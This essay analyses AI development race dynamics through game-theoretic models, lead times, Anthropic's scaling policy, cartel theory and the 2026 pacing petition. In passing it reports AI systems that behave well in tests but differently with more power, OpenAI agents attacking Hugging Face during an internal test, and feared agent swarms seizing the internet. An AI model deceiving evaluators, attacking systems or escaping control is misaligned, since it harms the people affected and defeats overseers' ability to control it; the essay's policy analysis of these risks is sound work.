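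The number of labs also affects whether rivals slow down when one lab does. Gan shows that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times the value each lab keeps whether it wins or not, and otherwise they speed up. With two labs, this condition always holds. With three, the prize has to be more than three times that value, and with five, more than fifteen times. This result is one of the better arguments for having very few developers, though it depends on how the model divides the prize. UChicago Harris reports a more optimistic result from the fixed-pool model, where competitors slow down if one company convincingly commits to safer development.

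### When extra rivals do less harm

In Gan's main version, the industry's total hazard doesn't grow when a lab joins and everyone keeps the same pace, because each lab accounts for a smaller part of it. It may be more realistic to assume that every lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, as in the formula $1-(1-p)^N$. A lab then takes as much of its own hazard into account with five labs in the race as with three. Using Gan's other numbers, the hurdle peaks at about 8.3% with three labs and falls to about 7.5% with five, so each lab may slow down a little as others enter. But more labs are adding to the danger, and in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rises with each addition.

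The strongest result in favour of extra rivals comes from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the economists behind the fixed-pool model. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but if any player goes past some unknown limit, everyone is wiped out. A single developer would choose a fairly safe level of restriction. Two rivals are the worst case, and beyond two, each additional player makes the others more careful.

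This reverses the result of Armstrong and colleagues because the number of players affects the harms and benefits of recklessness differently in the two models. In Armstrong's model, a team's own lost safety harms it only if it wins, so the expected harm shrinks as teams join. In Polborn's model, a player that breaks the limit dies whether or not it was going to win, so most of the expected harm stays the same. The benefit shrinks, however, because slightly looser restrictions are less likely to be enough to beat four rivals than to beat one.

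Suppose each player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and a technology that is 1% stronger improves a player's odds against a rival by about 35%. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players and 32% with five. But the formula only rules out gains from very small changes, and with five players, each would gain by loosening its restrictions by several percent in one step. Accounting for this raises the five-player figure to about 38%, so the extra players still reduce the risk, but not by much.

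These figures also assume the players settle on the safest outcome they could. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too, because no player can make the group safer by holding back alone. The result also assumes that newcomers are no keener to win than the existing players. In this model, the keenest player sets the level of risk for everyone. If a third player joins the first two and values winning twice as much as they do, the chance of catastrophe rises from 42% to about 56%. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is much keener to win than the others.

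Which model fits better depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If any developer's system could escape control and do irreversible damage, Polborn's assumption is closer to the truth. If the first developer to reach some level of capability determines the outcome, the earlier model fits better, and extra rivals are more worrying.

Publishing research may also remove the reason to race without removing any developers. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so speed doesn't help it win the prize. Each lab's research also makes every other lab's systems more advanced, so the lab bears the full danger that its research adds. The labs then slow to the pace of the common rule, with $N$ unchanged. Real companies would fall short of this because they publish late and keep some work private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who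 would get the findings too, and misuse, which could become easier if anyone could read how to build the most capable systems.

### Competing to be safer

All of these models treat safety as a competitive disadvantage, but it can also attract customers. Rivalry could then produce a "race to the top" in which developers try to outdo each other's precautions. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, suggests that an AI may need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's files is both dangerous and a bad product.

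Suppose we add to the model of Armstrong and colleagues a customer preference for safe products that offsets half the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions. In a hostile race where teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', two teams would then take full precautions instead of half, and with five teams the risk would fall from 80% to 60%. If the preference offset the whole disadvantage, every team would take full precautions and the number of rivals wouldn't matter.

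*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts a version of this argument. For many types of accident, fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in safety, which is often hard to distinguish from ordinary product improvement. But the paper argues that frontier companies neglect the longer-term research needed to investigate and prevent rare catastrophes. Even if such research would be in a company's long-term interest, the race for market dominance forces the company to focus on the short term.

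This seems right, because a race to the top depends on customers noticing the danger and caring about it. They notice when an agent breaks something, but they are much less likely to notice that a model that behaves well in tests would behave differently with more power. If that led to a permanent loss of control, it would be too late to switch suppliers. Competition can even reward weak safeguards against misuse, since attackers are customers who prefer them.

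Gray Swan's cheating tests show that competition hasn't brought all developers up to the same standard, even on fairly visible behaviour. The results are compatible with a race to the top between OpenAI and Anthropic, but SpaceXAI competes in the same market and did far worse.

### Has rivalry shortened testing?

The evidence that competition has reduced safety testing is mostly journalistic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rush their tests for dangerous capabilities, and treats them as evidence that the firms neglect catastrophic risks. Rushed tests are a concern, but it's hard to tell from such reports how much of the hurry is due to rivals. A company with no competitors could also be impatient for revenue, and tests can get shorter because developers have automated more of the work. Evidence that a developer changed its original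 testing schedule when a competitor announced a release would be more convincing.

There is better evidence that rivalry affects speed. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, as saying in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. If they meant it, both companies are moving faster than they would choose to without rivals. But it's also a convenient thing to say when nobody expects the others to stop.

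OpenAI's behaviour a month earlier is harder to dismiss as talk. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved resources away from planned products to respond. Because those resources came from other products and not from testing, this is evidence that OpenAI sped up, not that it became less careful. One close competitor was enough to cause this response. If that is typical, going from nine frontier developers to the three leading ones would do little to relieve the pressure.

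## A lead over rivals as time for safety work

A company might be able to take more time for safety work if even its closest competitor is far behind. AI Impacts makes this argument about a single safety-conscious company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied it to countries in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be well ahead of China by the time AI begins to automate AI research, which could be the most dangerous period. A country with a lead of a year or two could use some of it for safety work, but one with a lead of a month or two would have little room to slow down.

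The argument depends on four premises:

1. A developer that is well ahead can pause its capability work and still be in front when it resumes.
2. It can tell when to pause.
3. It will choose to pause instead of using the lead to get further ahead.
4. The extra months make a catastrophe less likely.

### How a nine-month lead runs out

Suppose a leader is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader stops capability work for six months and does only safety work, while the rival keeps going. When the leader resumes, the rival still needs three months to catch up, so the leader has a margin of three months. If the rival works $g$ times as fast as expected, the margin is

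$$M = \frac{9}{g} - 6.$$

A rival that speeds up by 25% cuts the margin to 1.2 months, and a 50% speedup eliminates it. Rivals can also speed up by learning from the leader. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of using millions of exchanges with American models to train their own, a practice called distillation.

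Theft is worse for the leader, because a rival that steals the leader's weights (the trained parameters of its model) gains the leader's capability almost immediately. If the theft happens halfway through the pause, the rival could be three months ahead by the end. With a 20% chance of such a theft, the leader's average margin is 1.8 months, but that average is misleading because the leader ends up either three months ahead or three months behind. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since a thief also needs chips and staff to improve a stolen model.

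Faster research also shortens the lead, because the rival can make up the same difference in capability in less time. If AI doubles the speed of everyone's capability research, the rival needs 4.5 months to catch up instead of nine. If safety research also doubles in speed, the leader can still finish before then, because six months of safety work takes three. But if safety research doesn't speed up, the rival overtakes the leader six weeks before the pause ends.

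| What happens | Rival catches up after | Length of pause | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps its expected speed | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Rival is 25% faster | 7.2 months | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| Rival is 50% faster | 6 months | 6 months | None |
| Rival steals the weights halfway through | 3 months | 6 months | −3 months |
| All research is twice as fast | 4.5 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
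| Only capability research is twice as fast | 4.5 months | 6 months | −1.5 months |

Even in the best case, the leader can pause like this only once. It resumes with a three-month lead, so a second six-month pause would leave it three months behind.

### The gaps in late 2026

No American developer appears to have a nine-month lead over its nearest rival. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score of 169 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top score was 150 when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it has since risen by about 1.6 points a month. At that rate, a five-point lead is worth roughly three months. About a week after Fable 5.2's release,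 OpenAI had a new model that scored five points more than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' separate index, though Fable 5.2 stayed ahead there.

Which developer leads also depends on the skill being measured. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and AI self-improvement. So a developer could lead on a general index without leading in the skills that make a system dangerous.

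Epoch AI used its index to compare the best Chinese and American models released since 2023. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's index instead, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because Moonshot is Chinese, the result is also a recent estimate of the Chinese lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity alone.

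| Comparison | Lag | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second US developer behind the first | About 3 months (5 points) | November 2026 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Chinese models behind US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model (Chinese) behind closed ones | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
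| Best US open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) behind closed ones | 177 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Barry |

These figures are rough, partly because companies release models weeks or months apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and compare the lines, which avoids such jumps. Both methods cover only publicly available models, and a lab may have reached the same score earlier with a private one.

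A bigger problem for the lead argument is that these measurements show how long ago the leader was at its rival's current level, but a leader planning a pause needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. The rival could take less time than the measured lead, because it can copy methods and use distillation, or more, if it runs short of chips.

### What the November chip rule may do

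The United States is trying to limit Chinese developers' supply of chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without having to import them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

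Less frequent releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose each Moonshot model comes out two months behind the frontier, roughly as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. With a release every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next model arrives, and averages five. With one release a year, it grows to 14 months and averages eight. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

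The actual effect could be smaller. The government may grant licences, other Chinese developers may release models in between, and according to Axios, Chinese companies have already obtained restricted chips through extensive smuggling networks. But Chinese developers start from a weak position. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States.

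Even if the rule works, it doesn't give any single American company a longer lead over its American rivals. If China were nine months behind, Anthropic could pause for six months and stay ahead of Moonshot, but OpenAI and Google would probably pass Anthropic within weeks or months. The American companies could use the time only by slowing down together, which would require a law or an agreement they all kept.

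### Whether a merger lengthens the lead

Merging the two leading developers removes the nearest rival, but the next one may be close behind. If Anthropic and OpenAI had merged in October 2026, their nearest rival would have been Google, whose Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind on Epoch AI's index. That gap equals about two months of progress at the recent pace, far too little for a six-month pause. If Google had joined the merger too, the Chinese developers would have remained as rivals. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens in China.

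A merger could also lengthen the lead by making the leader faster. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought says that if all Western developers pooled their compute, they might get further ahead of China and so have more time to pause later. But China could respond by pooling its own developers' resources and trying harder to steal the merged project's model weights. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Forethought concludes that the overall effect on the race with China is unclear.

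A fairly small speedup by a rival would cancel the benefit of a longer lead. Suppose a merger extends the lead from nine months to eleven but prompts the rival to work 25% faster. The rival then catches up after 8.8 months, slightly sooner than it would have without the merger.

A rival could also try to slow the leader down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other even though both would gain from cooperating. In the simplest version, they sabotage each other. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable, while shared dangers such as misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a leader that pauses can't assume its rival will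 wait.

### Whether a leader would pause

A common objection is that leaders use their leads to get further ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends as soon as one team succeeds, so a leader that knows the size of its lead can use all of it for safety. Real developers' competition has no such end point, and a longer lead can bring more customers, money and staff. If AI speeds up AI research, a longer lead also helps the leader build the next system. Developers could therefore have the most to lose by slowing down when the extra time would be most valuable for safety.

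Politics could also make a pause harder. Forethought points out that if a government merges its developers to beat China, it may find it difficult to slow down at the crucial time, even if the merger gives it a larger lead.

Anthropic has put in writing what it would do with a lead. The research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that early versions of the company's safety policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced that promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do.

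Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive put it more bluntly to Time, saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

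An appendix sets out what Anthropic would do in three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
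- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay.

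The first commitment resembles the argument that a lead gives a developer time for safety work. If Anthropic were nine months ahead and didn't consider a three-month lead significant, it could delay for up to six months. But the policy doesn't define "significant", and Anthropic decides for itself whether a lead qualifies. The appendix also contains no promise to delay in a close race against careless competitors, where racing does the most harm. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but kept an appendix on competitors.

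Anthropic may be too pessimistic about pausing alone. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint leads its rivals to slow down too, though real rivals may not respond that way.

A developer willing to pause also has to recognise when to do so. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. But it admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that it will often lack the information to know which of the three situations it is in. Competitors' unreleased models are the hardest to assess. Anthropic's commitment to delay requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, so uncertainty about those models is a reason for it to keep developing.

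### What the extra months buy

Nobody knows how much safer six months of work would make an AI system. Some safety problems may need a long series of experiments, where each builds on the last and extra time could help more than extra staff. Others may appear only in systems more capable than the one the leader has when it pauses.

The benefit of a lead also depends on whether the leader's safety work reaches its rivals. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a six-month pause lowers this to 5% for the leader. If a rival later builds a similar system without taking extra care, and the chances are independent, the total risk falls from 19% to 14.5%. If the leader shares its safety methods and the rival uses them equally well, the total falls to 9.75%. The pause therefore helps most when the leader shares these methods, though they may reveal something about how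 it builds its models.

The size of the lead matters most if the first sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome. The leader's pause then cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, as long as the leader stays ahead. If a rival builds that system during the pause, the risk is still 10%, or higher if the rival is less careful than the leader was before the pause.

Even a developer that is well behind can release a model that is dangerous if misused. Barry put Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, but in controlled tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it wrote working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help. A pause by the leader wouldn't take that ability away from anyone who had downloaded the model, although it could give software companies more time to prepare for the next one.

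## Whether a few developers can keep an agreement to slow down

Developers that would fall too far behind if they paused alone could slow down together. Such an agreement is structured like a cartel, in which rival firms agree to sell less to keep prices high. Every member does better if all hold back than if none do, but each does better still by cheating while the others keep their word. A developer that raced secretly during a joint slowdown could take the lead while its rivals spent their time on safety work.

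The best-known argument that small groups cooperate more easily comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member of a small group gets a larger share of any benefit the group creates, so it has more reason to contribute. Suppose one developer's restraint costs it $30 million and brings the industry $100 million in benefits, shared equally. If there are two developers, it gets $50 million of that and would hold back even without an agreement. With three it gets $33 million, which is barely enough, and with six it gets about $17 million, which is less than it gave up. Members of a small group also notice more easily when somebody stops contributing.

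Another economist, George Stigler, thought that cheating would usually destroy cartels. He argued in 1964 that members secretly cut their prices to win customers, and that a price war follows (Levenstein and Suslow 2006, *What Determines Cartel Success?*). Later theorists showed that a cartel can survive if its members are patient and well informed. How patient they have to be depends on how many there are.

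### The condition for keeping an agreement

In a simple pricing model, $N$ identical firms sell to customers who buy from whichever firm is cheapest. If all the firms keep the price high, they earn a total profit of $\Pi$ each period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of $\Pi$ for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again. The discount factor, $\delta$, is how much a profit of 1 in the next period is worth to a firm today.

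1. Keeping the agreement is worth $\frac{\Pi}{N}(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{\Pi}{N(1-\delta)}$.
2. Cheating is worth $\Pi$.
3. A firm therefore keeps the agreement if $\frac{1}{N(1-\delta)} \ge 1$, which means

$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{N}.$$

For the agreement to hold, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.83 with six. The threshold rises because a firm that cheats takes the whole market however many firms there are, while its share under the agreement shrinks as more firms join.

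A period here is the time that the others need to notice the cheating and respond. If firms discount future profits by 10% a year, an agreement between two of them survives as long as cheating comes to light within about seven years. With three firms the limit is about four years, and with six it is just under two. Rivals normally notice price cuts much sooner than that, so in an ordinary market six patient firms could keep an agreement too. (Meeting the condition only makes an agreement possible. The firms still have to reach one.)

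### Where AI differs from an ordinary cartel

A price war can wipe out a cheat's profits, but a developer that gets far enough ahead may have nothing to fear from its rivals. Let $w$ be the chance that cheating wins the whole market for good. If it doesn't, the cheat gets one good period and then nothing, as before. The condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{1 - 1/N}{1 - w}.$$

| Developers | Lowest discount factor if cheating can't win for good | With a 10% chance of winning for good | With a 20% chance |
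|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.93 | No agreement holds |

With six developers, no amount of patience is enough to keep the agreement once $w$ exceeds one sixth, because a cheat's chance of getting everything is then larger than its share under the agreement. With two developers, this happens only once $w$ exceeds one half. So the number of developers matters more here than in an ordinary cartel.

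AI progress is also harder to observe than prices. A developer can keep a new model to itself for months, and rivals may suspect cheating where there is none. Cartel members similarly can't tell whether a fall in their sales means that a rival has cut its price or that customers are buying less. A jump in a developer's test scores could come from a lucky discovery or from secretly breaking the agreement. Slow detection weakens an agreement more if developers expect the next year or two to decide who leads. If they value profits half as much for each year they have to wait, the time limit for detecting cheating falls to a year with two developers, seven months with three and three months with six.

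The danger of a catastrophe makes the agreement easier to keep, because a catastrophe would hurt the cheat too. With six developers, a discount factor of 0.95 and a 20% chance that the cheat wins for good, the agreement fails if cheating carries no risk of catastrophe. It holds if cheating has at least a 31% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys every firm's profits before the cheat collects any. That is a very high chance, and a developer that believed the danger was much smaller would still cheat.

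### Laboratory markets and real cartels

Even an agreement that nobody can break may fail because firms prefer to stay out of it. Selten showed this in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (1973). In the model, firms first decide whether to join negotiations. Those that join can agree on binding limits to their output, and then every firm decides how much to sell. If all $N$ firms join, they split a profit of 1/4, so each gets $1/(4N)$. A firm that stays out while the others restrict their output gets 1/16. With four firms the two amounts are equal, but with five, a member gets only 1/20 and would earn more by staying out.

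In Selten's model, a cartel always forms with two to four firms. With five, it forms about 22% of the time, and with six, about 1%. By this standard, the three leading AI developers are few enough to form a cartel, and the nine on the wider list are probably too many. But the exact cutoff depends on Selten's simple assumptions about costs and demand, which don't describe AI companies.

In experiments where people play the part of firms, collusion breaks down with even fewer firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms. Each firm chose how much to produce, and the results were compared with the output firms would choose if each looked after only itself. There was some collusion in markets with two firms, while markets with three tended to produce the benchmark amount. Firms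 in markets of four or five never colluded, and output there was typically at or above the benchmark.

More practice doesn't seem to remove the difference. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 periods, pairs of firms slowly became more collusive, but no market of four became permanently collusive. However, *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several later experiments in which the number of firms mattered specifically when participants couldn't communicate. AI developers could talk, publish commitments and admit inspectors, so the experiments are better evidence about restraint without communication than about an explicit agreement.

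Among real cartels, the number of members seems to matter less. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels had two to 35 members and lasted 8.1 years on average. The number of members had no measurable effect on how likely a cartel was to break up. Their earlier survey of many studies found an average life of about five years, though many cartels collapsed within a year and some lasted decades. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* found that 120 cartels in Brazil lasted four years on average, and that about a fifth of them lasted less than three months.

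These lifespans are mildly encouraging, since a slowdown may not have to last as long as the cartels did. Amodei hopes it could allow a year or two for safety work, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). But the data cover only cartels that formed and, in most samples, were caught. Very short-lived cartels are more likely to escape notice, and many of the large ones needed a trade association to organise them. Having few developers could still make an agreement easier to reach, even if it doesn't make the agreement last longer.

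Cartels also end for reasons other than the cheating that worried Stigler. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed detailed studies of 19 industries, covering 50 periods of collusion. They found that new competitors ended just over a third of the periods, disputes over terms ended about a quarter, and cheating ended less than a tenth. In broader statistical samples, cheating and disagreement together accounted for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns. Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 recent cartels, but developers face that risk only if the law treats a slowdown as a cartel.

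The cartels that lasted relied on information more than on punishment. About 80% of the 81 cartels exchanged data on sales, output or prices, and some had auditors certify the figures. In a third of them, members that sold more than their quota typically had to buy the difference from members that had sold less. Cartels with this kind of scheme were less likely to collapse on their own, while those that retaliated against cheats were more likely to. Collapse was also more likely when a member earned too little to pay the interest on its debts, because it couldn't afford to wait for future profits.

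Developers could copy the way cartels monitor their members, but compensation would be harder to copy. A developer that got ahead by accident can't hand back its lead, though it could share its method or wait for the others. Cartels also tolerate a fair amount of minor cheating, but an AI agreement might break down under the same amount if a small secret lead helped a developer take the next step faster.

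### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Cartel theory does not account for the risk of catastrophe. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) makes that risk central to a model with two firms. Each firm can set its speed at any time, from zero (a complete pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between zero and one. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both face a hazard that stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

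Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems remain above the threshold until safety catches up. A firm's profit is $e^{\alpha A - \beta B}$, where $A$ is its own capability and $B$ is its rival's. Its profit therefore rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, but because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level with each other advance at the same rate as safety if they are at the threshold, pause if they are slightly above it, and race if they are too far above it.

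Which strategy is stable, meaning neither firm gains by departing from it, depends on the hazard. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 40% a year and $\beta$ is 20%, safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is constant above the threshold.

| Hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 10% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 10% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
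| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

In the low region, the firms race even though there are only two of them and each can see exactly what the other is doing. Their profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both keep to the speed of safety, so racing is worth more to both as long as the hazard is below 10% a year. At 5%, they race despite a 39% chance of catastrophe within ten years. Better enforcement wouldn't help, because the firms count only their own lost profits, and by that measure both would be worse off under an agreement to pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

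The firms in the model know the hazard, but real developers have to estimate it. If one developer estimates it at 5% a year and the other at 15%, the first has a reason to race no matter what the second does. So a merger that left only two developers wouldn't produce restraint unless both believed the danger was serious.

An agreement could make the most difference in the middle region. Both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from it. Slowing down alone isn't enough. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for a rival that never stops racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. (Gan's model is more hopeful about one lab's restraint.)

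In the high region, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm, so a leader at the threshold can keep both firms safe until its rival catches up. That short period of safety is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up.

Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by keeping to its speed. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed in the example, the two limits would fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%. More patient firms are also more likely to keep to the pace if the hazard rises with distance from the threshold. But an agreement can come too late to prevent a race. With a hazard of 15% and profits discounted by 25% a year, two firms that are level will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about 15 months. Otherwise they prefer to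 race.

### Why hidden progress undermines pacing

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case in which a firm deploys its internal models after a fixed lag, and its rival can't see them until then. During the lag, a firm can race without its rival knowing. By the time the rival responds, the firm that cheated has a lead that the rival can't close by racing. The cheating firm then earns higher profits until a catastrophe happens.

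The lag matters only in the middle region, because pacing fails in the low region and holds in the high region whatever the lag. In the middle region, pacing holds only up to some maximum lag, which is shorter when the hazard is lower. With the numbers used above, that maximum is about four years at a hazard of 15% a year but only about eight months at 11%. Two developers that thought the danger was just serious enough to justify slowing down would therefore need to know a lot about each other's unreleased models.

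These limits are probably too generous. In the model, a firm's top speed never changes, whereas a real developer could use a hidden AI model to speed up its research. The model also assumes that only deployed systems are dangerous, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside them.

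### What a third developer or an outsider changes

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. The threat of a general race could in principle restrain three firms as well as two, but all of them would have to believe that the hazard is high enough to justify slowing down. If each firm independently has an 80% chance of believing this, the chance that they all do is 64% with two firms, 51% with three and 26% with six.

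Cartel researchers use the term "maverick" for a firm that is more likely than the others to undermine an agreement. If a more cooperative firm buys the maverick, collusion becomes easier. A merger between two developers that already want to slow down would do much less to sustain an agreement, because the maverick would still be independent.

A developer that never joins the agreement may be a bigger problem than one that joins and cheats. A cartel of vitamin B6 makers operated in the early 1990s, but Chinese producers outside it raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the members decided to end the agreement the following year. An outsider in AI could also take customers from the members, and once its systems passed the safety threshold, everyone would be exposed to a danger that the members' restraint doesn't remove.

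How soon that happens depends on how fast the outsider can progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped completely. If they only slowed to half speed, a rival moving at three quarters of their full speed would need three years. If a shortage of chips limited the rival to half speed too, it would never catch up. Restricting an outsider's computing power could therefore do more to sustain an agreement than removing one of its members.

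If the outsider is foreign, the members may be unable to inspect it or take it to court. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, with each country in place of a firm. Each government would then have to restrain all of its own developers and find out what the other country's developers were doing before they released anything. Under some proposals that Fudenberg and Koh cite, countries would enforce such an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. That threat could deter a secret race only if the other country discovered the race in time.

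## Antitrust law and the 2026 proposals to slow down together

An agreement to slow AI development could break American antitrust law, which bans most cartels. The leading developers began publicly discussing such an agreement in 2026, and some asked the government for permission. Whether they should get it depends on what else they might agree on while negotiating it.

### From a petition to a request for a waiver

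On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the option to slow down but didn't ask anyone to use it yet.

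Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. The total later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

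Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

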